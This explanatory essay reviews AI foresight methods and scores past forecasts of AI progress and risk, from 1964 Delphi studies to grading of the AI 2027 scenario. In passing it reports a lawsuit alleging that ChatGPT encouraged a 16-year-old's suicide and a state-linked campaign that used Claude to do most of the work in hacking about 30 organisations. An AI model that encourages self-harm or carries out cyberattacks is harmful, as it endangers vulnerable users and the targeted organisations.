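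Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, found that the effects people anticipate vary with their background and their attitude to AI. Recruiting more writers of the same kind may therefore add less than recruiting a few who differ. The participants in the news study were mostly white and well educated, so they probably missed some effects.

These studies show that different people notice different things, but they don't show who is right. The news stories are set in 2028, so researchers can soon check them.

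### Lists of harms from language models

Language models can produce a long list of possible harms in seconds. *RiskLens* (2026) describes three tools that help developers produce such lists. AHA! writes examples of harm to different groups of people. ExploreGen suggests uses for a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble what a developer is building. RiskLens itself ranks past incidents by comparing the product's features with those of each incident.

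Past incidents make a danger concrete, but they can't reveal one that has never occurred. News reports have much the same weakness. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analyses the negative effects of AI that news media prioritise. Such coverage may reveal little about effects that journalists haven't noticed.

Zhou and colleagues tried to find less obvious harms by having AI agents play different people, such as a parent, a pharmacist and a regulator. The agents suggest further people whom the product might affect and pass risks to one another. The software gives priority to risks from roles that connect otherwise separate groups. For an AI companion chatbot, the "parent" agent suggested that children might come to depend on it too much. Raters gave this the top score for novelty, although researchers had already written about it.

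Zhou and colleagues compared the software agents' output with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops, and only 108 of those risks matched anything the agents had produced. They based the quality scores on these matches, so the scores exclude any risk that only the agents found.

They also tested whether the software's list could help people think further. Eleven teams of young chatbot users filled in a Futures Wheel, five starting from a list by practitioners and six from the software's list.

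| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Software's list |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order | 5.2 | 7.2 |

The teams with the software's list found more risks, and all the extra ones were second- or third-order. But 11 teams is a small sample, and the result concerns a single product. A longer list of risks also isn't necessarily a better one.

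*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops with 54 people, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant's effect depended on the product being assessed. For a companion chatbot, teams with AI produced 48 per cent more ideas, which raters judged more plausible but no more original. Half of the extra ideas were benefits and only a fifth were risks. For software that allocates donated kidneys, the quality of ideas hardly improved, perhaps because participants knew too little about transplants to use the AI's suggestions.

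Govers and colleagues also noticed that the risks participants came up with themselves more often concerned wider society and the longer term, while the AI mostly listed limits of the model. One participant said the team became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short. Teams should therefore write their own list before asking the AI what they have missed, as several participants preferred to do.

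Models can also write stories about a proposed law. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used GPT-4 to write pairs of stories about generative AI and the media, one without a labelling rule and one with it. People rated 117 pairs and thought the rule would reduce harm to jobs and well-being but do little for social cohesion or security. However, the rule's effects in each story came from GPT-4, so the ratings partly measure the model's predictions about the law.

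### The 2018 report on malicious use

An exercise probably influenced a decision if the decision came later, the people who made it cited the exercise, and they weren't already planning to do the same thing. Few cases meet all three conditions.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI over the following five years. The 26 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies. They argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, so more attackers could reach more victims. It would also make new attacks possible and help attackers choose targets more precisely.

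| Threat described in 2018 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Imitating people to deceive victims | In early 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with fake colleagues |
| Automated hacking | In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations |
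| Mass political persuasion | In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns that used its models, none of which had reached a large audience |
| Terrorist drone swarms and deliberately crashed self-driving cars | No large attack of either kind had become public by the start of 2026, though armies had used drones with some AI guidance in Ukraine |

The digital threats have developed further than the physical ones. This makes sense because a criminal can copy software at almost no cost, while a drone attack still requires equipment and someone to get it near the target. The hacking case also came well after the five years were up.

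The scale of the harm is harder to judge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminals and government-linked attackers now use general-purpose AI, and people misuse it for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but there is little systematic data on how often this happens. AI manipulation of public opinion is documented but not yet widespread. Brundage and colleagues therefore identified several real threats, but this doesn't show that they judged their relative importance correctly.

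They also recommended that researchers consider possible misuse before publishing and explore alternatives to full openness. A year later OpenAI did both.

### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account, explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released them in stages over nine months while it and its partners studied the risks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

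OpenAI cited fear of misuse when it decided to delay GPT-2, so that fear almost certainly caused the delay. The evidence that the 2018 report influenced the decision is more circumstantial. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei contributed to the report and then worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI. Miles Brundage, its lead author, joined the company and helped write the account of the release. But people who were already worried about misuse might have delayed the model even if they had never written a report, and both the report and the delay may have resulted from that worry.

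By November 2019 OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far" and released the largest version of GPT-2. This doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest criminals, or OpenAI may have missed some cases. Two graduate students had also published their own copy of the largest version in August, so the company couldn't fully control access.

Later attempts ran into the same problem. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the model itself later. Somebody leaked the model after 12 days. Researchers usually need weeks, months or even years to study a system's social effects properly.

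*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. Outside testers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the company would shut them out next time. A board would make the time before full release more useful, though it would not prevent leaks.

### From Bletchley to the United Nations

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week earlier, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had published *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper to inform the talks. The paper identified misuse, social harm and loss of control as risks. Its outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who had warned of catastrophic risks, and Arvind Narayanan, who later argued that AI is a normal technology. DSIT stressed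 that the paper was not government policy. GO-Science wrote the first set of British scenarios for the same summit, and they later became an annex to the paper.

At the summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that named similar dangers, and several companies agreed to let governments test models before release. Britain also turned its AI taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

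DSIT's paper cannot have caused most of this. The government had set up the taskforce in the spring and announced the summit in June. The prime minister announced the institute on 26 October, one day after the paper came out. The paper may have given delegates a shared vocabulary and influenced the wording of the declaration. A historian would need to compare drafts from before and after 25 October to find out how much.

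The Bletchley summit's own influence on what followed is much clearer. Countries there backed a shared scientific report chaired by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report and would probably not exist in this form without the summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before another international summit.

The report by design recommends no policies, so countries have no advice to adopt or reject, and it is harder to trace any decision back to it. This helps governments with different views accept its findings, though Time magazine reported that the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to back the second.

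In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a larger version of the same arrangement, a scientific panel on AI whose 40 members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, over American objections, and the panel issued a preliminary report in July. The panel has to be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do.

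Unlike most foresight groups, the UN panel has a guaranteed audience. Its findings go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments. The General Assembly set the first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. But governments do not have to respond, and a few months is too short a time to credit the preliminary report with any change in national law.

### Legal warning channels

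A report can be ignored more easily than a warning that the law tells someone to consider. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The panel can do so for either of two reasons:

- It suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level.
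- It suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which would give the developer extra duties.

The second reason matters because the Act's compute threshold can miss capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Meta used about four times that to train Llama 3.1 405B. With better algorithms, a developer could train an equally capable model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the panel could still draw attention to it.

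An alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Act then allows but does not require the Commission to demand information, test the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. A simple improvement would be to make the Commission publish a reply to every alert within a fixed time, leaving out confidential details.

The panel also needs enough information to raise an alert. Companies hold the best evidence about their unreleased models, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a company but must justify the request, which is difficult if the panel doesn't know what the company has found.

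In the defence authorisation act for 2026, the US Congress told the defence department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee, led by senior officials, is to analyse where advanced AI is heading, including the possibility of artificial general intelligence, and to propose policies for systems more capable than today's.

This committee's members can change their own department's plans, which the European experts cannot do. They are also less independent, since they would have to criticise programmes that they or their colleagues run. The law names artificial general intelligence, so predictions about it had clearly reached Congress, though it is impossible to say which ones mattered. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to judge whether its work affects any decision.

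### Bringing in the public

Experts use all these channels to warn officials. Cremer and Whittlestone argue that the people whom AI affects should also have a say. A small group of companies and government agencies makes most of the important choices about AI, and their interests can differ from the public's. The public also knows things that experts don't, such as how people use a product at home. Members of the public often learn enough about a technology to contribute usefully, and in a varied group some individual errors cancel out.

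The last argument works only if people's errors are independent. Suppose 25 people each misjudge a probability by about 20 percentage points, and their errors are independent. The typical error of their average is only 20/√25, or 4 points. But if they have all read the same alarming headlines and guess 10 points too high as a result, averaging won't remove that shared error. Organisers therefore need people with different experiences and should give them balanced information.

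The studies of scenario writing support involving a variety of people, since consumers, content creators and technology workers noticed different dangers. They give less support to replacing specialists with the public, because specialists are more likely to know about effects that ordinary users never see. Cremer and Whittlestone propose using early-warning milestones to prompt public debates. This saves the public's time, but it lets experts set the agenda unless citizens can add their own topics.

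Such debates are hard to connect to decisions. In a representative democracy, elected politicians make the laws and don't have to follow a citizens' panel. Cremer and Whittlestone also warn that organisers sometimes consult the public mainly to win approval for a technology they have already chosen. Success is also hard to measure, because some organisers want better decisions while others want fairer ones or a better-informed public.

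Timing can also limit a panel's effect. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, 60 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends discussing AI. Negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to change much of the law's text, though it could still influence how officials applied it.

A government could avoid this by recruiting a standing panel in advance and convening it when an early-warning milestone is reached. Recruiting people from scratch might take longer than the eight weeks of warning that ARC-AGI-3 scores gave. The government could also promise to publish, before it finishes drafting a law, which of the panel's proposals it accepts and why it rejects the others. Anyone could then compare the proposals with the final text to see whether the panel had made a difference.

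## How past exercises compare with what happened

Officials can judge how far to trust a new scan, survey or scenario by checking how earlier ones turned out. A fair check has to count the important developments that nobody flagged as well as the predictions that came true.

### Scoring a scan

England's National Horizon Scanning Centre warned the health service about new medical technologies. Researchers checked its predictions as they would a diagnostic test, by comparing them with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later.

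Sensitivity is the share of important technologies that the centre had flagged, which came to 71 per cent. Specificity is the share of unimportant technologies that it had rightly left unflagged, which was 73 per cent. Suppose a centre with these scores examines 100 technologies, of which 20 matter:

| | Matters | Doesn't matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 58 | 64 |
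| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The centre catches 14 of the 20 important technologies and raises 22 false alarms, so about 39 per cent of its warnings prove right.

In the real study, only 14 per cent of warnings proved right, because important technologies were much rarer. The published percentages fit a sample of about 122 technologies, seven of them important. The centre would have flagged five of those seven, along with 31 of the other 115. In a field where few technologies are important, most warnings will be false alarms even if the scanners are good at recognising the important ones.

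There were so few important technologies that one more miss would have cut the sensitivity from 71 to 57 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore wide, from 36 to 92 per cent, and the centre may have been anywhere from fairly poor to excellent at identifying important technologies.

The overall share of correct calls would be misleading here. Someone who flagged nothing would have been right about 115 of the 122 technologies, or 94 per cent. The centre was right about 73 per cent, but it would have warned the health service about five technologies that the other person would have missed.

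### Fifteen conservation issues after ten years

The conservation scientists whose annual scan now includes AI ran their first in 2009. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed how that scan's 15 topics had developed in scientific papers and the news. Five had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged.

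Thirty-three per cent of the warnings proved right if only widespread effects count, or 73 per cent if moderate ones count too. News coverage measures attention as well as impact. For example, journalists write a lot about synthetic meat, but people eat very little of it.

The review cannot show what share of the important developments the panel caught (its sensitivity), because it started from the topics on the list. The panel's 11 successes would be half of the little-known developments that turned out to matter for conservation by 2019 if there were 22, or a tenth if there were 110. To measure this, someone who had never seen the 2009 list would have to write down the developments that mattered most and then check how many the panel had included.

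Organisers could also track the issues that a panel rejects. The 2026 conservation panel dropped 20 of its 35 shortlisted issues. If those 20 turn out to matter as often as the 15 it published, the final round of debate and voting did not improve the selection.

### What experts expected of AI from 1964 to 1992

Forecasters included AI in some of the earliest large Delphi studies. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, questioned 82 people for the RAND Corporation, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. One of the study's six panels dealt with automation. The table compares some of that panel's forecasts with the situation today.

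| Item in the 1964 study | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated looking up of legal information | Commercial databases offered this in the 1970s |
| Machine translation with correct grammar | Common only after neural networks improved it in the 2010s |
| Computers interpret medical symptoms | Widely available, though doctors usually make the decision |
| Robots collect refuse and do housework | Few homes have a robot that does more than clean floors or mow a lawn |
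| A machine understands printed IQ tests and scores above 150 | General-purpose AI models can now take such tests, including the diagrams |
| Automated highways and self-driving cars | Driverless taxis operate in some cities, but on ordinary roads |

A separate panel on scientific breakthroughs also considered translation. In Gordon and Helmer's list of that panel's items, ordered by median date, translation came before reliable weather forecasts, which the panel expected by 1975. Its translation forecast was therefore several decades too early. The automation panel also expected household robots before a machine with a high IQ score, but AI learned to answer difficult written questions long before it could tidy a kitchen.

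Nearly all the automation panellists considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Most thought governments would prevent severe disruption, and rated retraining as both desirable and likely. Computers took over much clerical work in the following decades, but there was no mass unemployment as a result. The problem may have been smaller than the panel thought, or new jobs and retraining may have solved it.

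RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) concludes that many of the study's predictions came true and gives artificial organs as an example. RAND is a sympathetic judge of its own study, and "many" doesn't specify what share came true. The predictions also included breeding intelligent animals for low-grade labour and communicating by telepathy.

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys had been at least partly realized by the end of 2009. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute IFENG, distinguishes topics that were fully realized from those partly realized roughly 20 years after each survey.

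| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of the successes are partial, and assessors could call a topic partly realised if it had come about "from some viewpoints". The later surveys included more basic science, which may take longer to produce a finished result, so the fall in full successes doesn't prove that the experts got worse. The assessors didn't compare forecast and actual years, so a topic that arrived 15 years late still counts as a success.

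Many of the 1971 questions about information technology concerned networks. Experts forecast a worldwide reservation system for transport and hotels by 1980 and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. They anticipated many services the internet later provided, but not the internet itself.

The 1992 survey included "artificial intelligence technology that mimicks the thought process in the brain", with a forecast date of 2017. Assessors judged it partly realised by the end of 2009, eight years early. But this was before the big successes of deep learning, and the description is so vague that a generous assessor could have counted some programs from the 1950s.

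Assessors can also give up on an idea too soon. In 1977, experts forecast that by 1996 people would be able to program computers by voice. Assessors marked this as unrealised because there was little need for it. People can now describe a program aloud to an AI agent, which writes it.

### Forecasts of recent AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament. At the time, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The table gives the average probabilities that the two groups assigned to what actually happened in AI.

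| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

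(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. On the olympiad question the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent earns (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' 8.6 per cent earns 0.84. Both are terrible, but one question proves little, because about one in 43 events with a probability of 2.3 per cent should happen. The four results together are more worrying, though they are not four independent tests, since the same improvements in language models raised all the scores.

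The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt got similar results from an earlier experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters were still too cautious. Superforecasters often do well by assuming that the world changes slowly, but that is a bad assumption for AI test scores.

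Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* partly anticipated these results in 2017, arguing that single breakthroughs are unpredictable but that progress over longer periods is regular enough for experts to forecast.

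Some of the dates predicted in that 2016 survey were too late and others too early. Respondents expected AI to match people at translating languages by 2024, which was roughly right. They expected it to match people at writing high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots were writing good essays by 2023. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, which did not happen.

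The largest known error concerns mathematics. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by about 2050. Understanding AI reported that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude. A day later the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct.

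The survey's 50 per cent date of 2050 left some chance of success by 2026. Alpöge also guided the approach, so a strict grader could question whether the AI did enough of the work by itself. Still, anyone who planned for 2050 was wrong by 24 years.

People who already expected rapid progress made more accurate forecasts over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses 421 forecasts for the end of 2025. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

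| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technological change as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

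Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But a respondent who started from $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion, which was still too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

### The British assessment of risks to 2025

In October 2023 the British government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* to accompany its paper for the Bletchley summit. The assessment includes a yardstick that converts words into percentages, such as 25 to 35 per cent for "unlikely" and at least 95 per cent for "almost certain". This makes several of its claims unusually easy to score.

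| Claim about the period to 2025 | Probability given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of development slows | 25–35% | No, developers made large gains in 2025 |
| Companies release larger and better language models | 95–100% | Yes |
| Open-source models overtake the best commercial ones | 10–20% | No, though Chinese open models came close |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | 25–35% | No, though it did most of the work in one campaign |
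| Physical supply chains still hinder sophisticated terrorist attacks | 95–100% | Yes, as far as anyone has made public |
| Criminals use AI to make fraud and other crimes more frequent and sophisticated | 80–90% | Probably, but few systematic data exist |
| Criminals use AI to create novel malware | "Less likely" | Some did build malware with AI, but its novelty is debatable |
| Political and social risks become as significant as digital ones | None | Probably not |
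| Synthetic media make up a large proportion of online content by 2026 | "Could" | Yes for new web articles, on one estimate |

The first five claims have both a probability and a fairly clear outcome. Their average Brier score, using the middle of each probability range, is 0.04, which is very good. But some were easy to get right, as few people in 2023 doubted that companies would release better language models.

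The claim about hacking was right, but only narrowly. Anthropic disclosed the mostly automated campaign in November 2025. In April 2026, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software flaws by itself, including some in every major operating system. An official who took "unlikely by 2025" to mean "not for many years" would have been badly unprepared.

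The government seems to have overestimated the political effects. Many countries held elections in 2024, and AI-generated fakes circulated, but Meta reported that they made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation on political and social topics that its fact-checkers rated around major elections. The fakes may still have influenced people in ways this figure doesn't capture.

Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of new articles in a sample of English-language web pages. It also found that search engines rarely showed these articles. Whether synthetic media are a "large proportion of online content" therefore depends on whether one counts what is published or what people read.

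The assessment also missed emotional dependence on chatbots and chatbots that encourage self-harm, even though it defined safety as including people's wellbeing. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The government did correctly say that unanticipated risks would "almost certainly" emerge, but that is true of almost any new technology and gave nobody a reason to study how chatbots affect teenagers.

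### Who has graded *AI 2027*

Several people have graded *AI 2027* since its publication in April 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post from the end of September, found progress only about a month behind the scenario. The predictions it checked were the easiest to get right, because they covered the first few months.

In February 2026, two of the scenario's writers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more detailed grading, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It concludes that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive claims were on track. At that pace, an event that the scenario places 24 months after the start would happen after about 37 months.

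The result depends on how the graders combine 15 measurements. Seven of them concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category before combining the categories. A direct average of all 15 would have been 75 per cent, and the median 84 per cent. The time-horizon result is even less certain. Progress was 104 per cent as fast as in a central version of the team's model, but 66 per cent as fast as in the team's originally published graph, which contained an error.

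The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. The increase may be partly because the team stopped counting some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. The team said its biggest error was about public attention to AI. It also called the section on mid-2026 more of a miss, because China had apparently not merged its AI companies' projects as the story described.

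*AI 2027 tracker* (2026) follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In April 2026, it rated 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, 13 as only emerging and nine as not yet testable. The predictions about AI's abilities were mostly late, but those about security and government were often early. The grader, who works on corporate AI projects in Hamburg, has no connection with the scenario's writers but uses their gradings as a reference, so the results aren't completely independent.

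FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed a more cautious forecast to the original project. In its own April 2026 review, it found the similarities between the story and real events "unnerving" and moved its forecast for AI that outperforms the best programmers from 2032 to 2031. The one-year change suggests the similarities impressed the company less than its wording implies.

The annual State of AI Report provides a rough comparison, although its writers grade their own forecasts. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. A forecaster can raise this kind of score by choosing safer predictions, so it is a poor measure of skill unless readers also know how surprising each prediction was.

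### Do the errors lean one way?

Much of the evidence supports the common view that AI's abilities arrive sooner than expected, while its social effects arrive later or take a different form. Forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI's performance in mathematics. But mass unemployment did not follow the automation of office work, AI-generated fakes did not dominate the 2024 elections, and fewer Americans than expected named technology as their country's biggest problem.

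But there are too many exceptions for a general rule. The abilities described in *AI 2027* have mostly arrived late, as did machine translation and robots that fold laundry. Revenue, which is a social effect of a sort, reached nearly twice the level forecasters expected. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", and it did. Public concern may simply have come later, since the share of Britons who named AI as a likely cause of human extinction doubled in the year to September 2026.

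Whether a forecast is too high or too low depends partly on who made it. Superforecasters in 2022 mostly expected slow progress and were too low, while *AI 2027* predicted very fast progress and was too high. An official who knows a forecaster's general view of AI can therefore guess which way that person is likely to be wrong, at least until the forecaster adjusts.

Progress that requires physical equipment has also tended to be slower than forecast. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 10,000 tonnes. Energy and transport forecasts also had low success rates in the Japanese surveys. One reason may be that engineers can wait years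 for a new plant, whereas developers can test a software change within hours.

Biology is a partial exception to this pattern. Of the 13 topics in Japan's 1992 survey that arrived more than five years early, nine came from life science or medicine, although assessors judged all of them only partly realised. In another survey, experts forecast that livestock would be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, shortly after the experts answered. Yokoo attributes such misses partly to the use of medians, which hide the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

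Drug companies usually mispredict when their products will be licensed, even though they know those products well. In *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016) checked 108 company predictions of when European regulators would approve a drug. Only 24 per cent were right to within a month, and most of the wrong ones were too early. Companies did better at predicting when they would apply for approval, with 44 per cent right, probably because they control more of that process. AI companies may likewise predict the dates of their own research more reliably than when hospitals or schools will use the results.

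Predictions made closer to the event were only slightly more accurate. About 27 per cent of the predictions that companies made within two years of approval were accurate, compared with 20 per cent of earlier ones. Nearly two-thirds of the accurate predictions were short-term, but the paper's abstract reports that nearly two-thirds of short-term predictions were accurate, which makes the difference seem much larger. Confusing sensitivity (the share of events that were predicted) with the share of warnings that were correct is the same kind of mistake.

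### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning can look like a false alarm if people act on it. The centre discussed earlier flagged 36 technologies, 14 of which were going to matter. Suppose those 14 would have mattered because hospitals wasted money on them, and the warnings led officials to prevent this in seven cases. Only seven of the 36 warnings would then appear right, so the share of warnings that appear right would fall from 39 to 19 per cent. Thirteen technologies would end up mattering, seven of which the centre had flagged, so its measured sensitivity would fall from 70 to 54 per cent.

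This problem also affects the real study, because the health service used early warnings to control which technologies spread. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer had already listed self-defeating prophecies among the objections to their method. People whose warnings were wrong can also use the problem as an excuse, by claiming that the warning prevented the outcome.

When a predicted harm doesn't occur, forecasters may say that people acted to prevent it. They can make that excuse testable by giving two probabilities in advance, one if nobody acts and one if a particular measure is in place. For example, a forecaster might predict that voice fraud will double in countries where banks keep using voice checks but not where they drop them. If fraud stays flat in both groups, the prediction was wrong and the measure didn't prevent an increase.

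### Vague wording and hindsight

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. Gordon and Helmer first asked when drugs to control personality would come into use, and the median answer was 2050. When they specified widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, the median moved to 2000. After they excluded alcohol and told the panel the reasons for the disagreement, it was 1983. They couldn't tell how much of the shift came from the new wording, since the feedback and the panel's membership had also changed.

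Forecasts can be as vague about dates as about events. The British assessment refers to "by 2025", "to 2025" and "the next 18 months", a period that would run from October 2023 to April 2025. The hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 falls outside the 18 months but within the calendar year. If the attackers had automated everything, graders could have disagreed about whether the government was wrong.

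Scenarios are harder to grade because a story has no fixed list of claims. A reader who knows what happened can find a passage that resembles it in almost any long story about the future of AI. For example, FutureSearch compares *AI 2027*'s prediction that an AI company would sideline employees sympathetic to AI safety with the US government's attempt in 2026 to bar Anthropic from federal contracts. The political reasoning may be similar, but the scenario describes employees losing influence inside a company, whereas Anthropic lost customers.

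Whether a development came earlier or later than predicted can depend on which passage of the forecast a reviewer matches it to in hindsight. *AI 2027 tracker* matches the hacking ability of Mythos Preview to a model that the AI 2027 scenario places in early 2027, which means the ability arrived about a year early. FutureSearch matches the same ability to a passage about late 2025, which means it arrived a few months late.

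Writers can prevent much of this by publishing a list of dated claims alongside a scenario, with a test for each claim and the name of someone else who will grade them. Graders could also score the real predictions mixed with invented ones that sound equally plausible, without knowing which are which. If the invented predictions score as well as the real ones, the grading is too generous.
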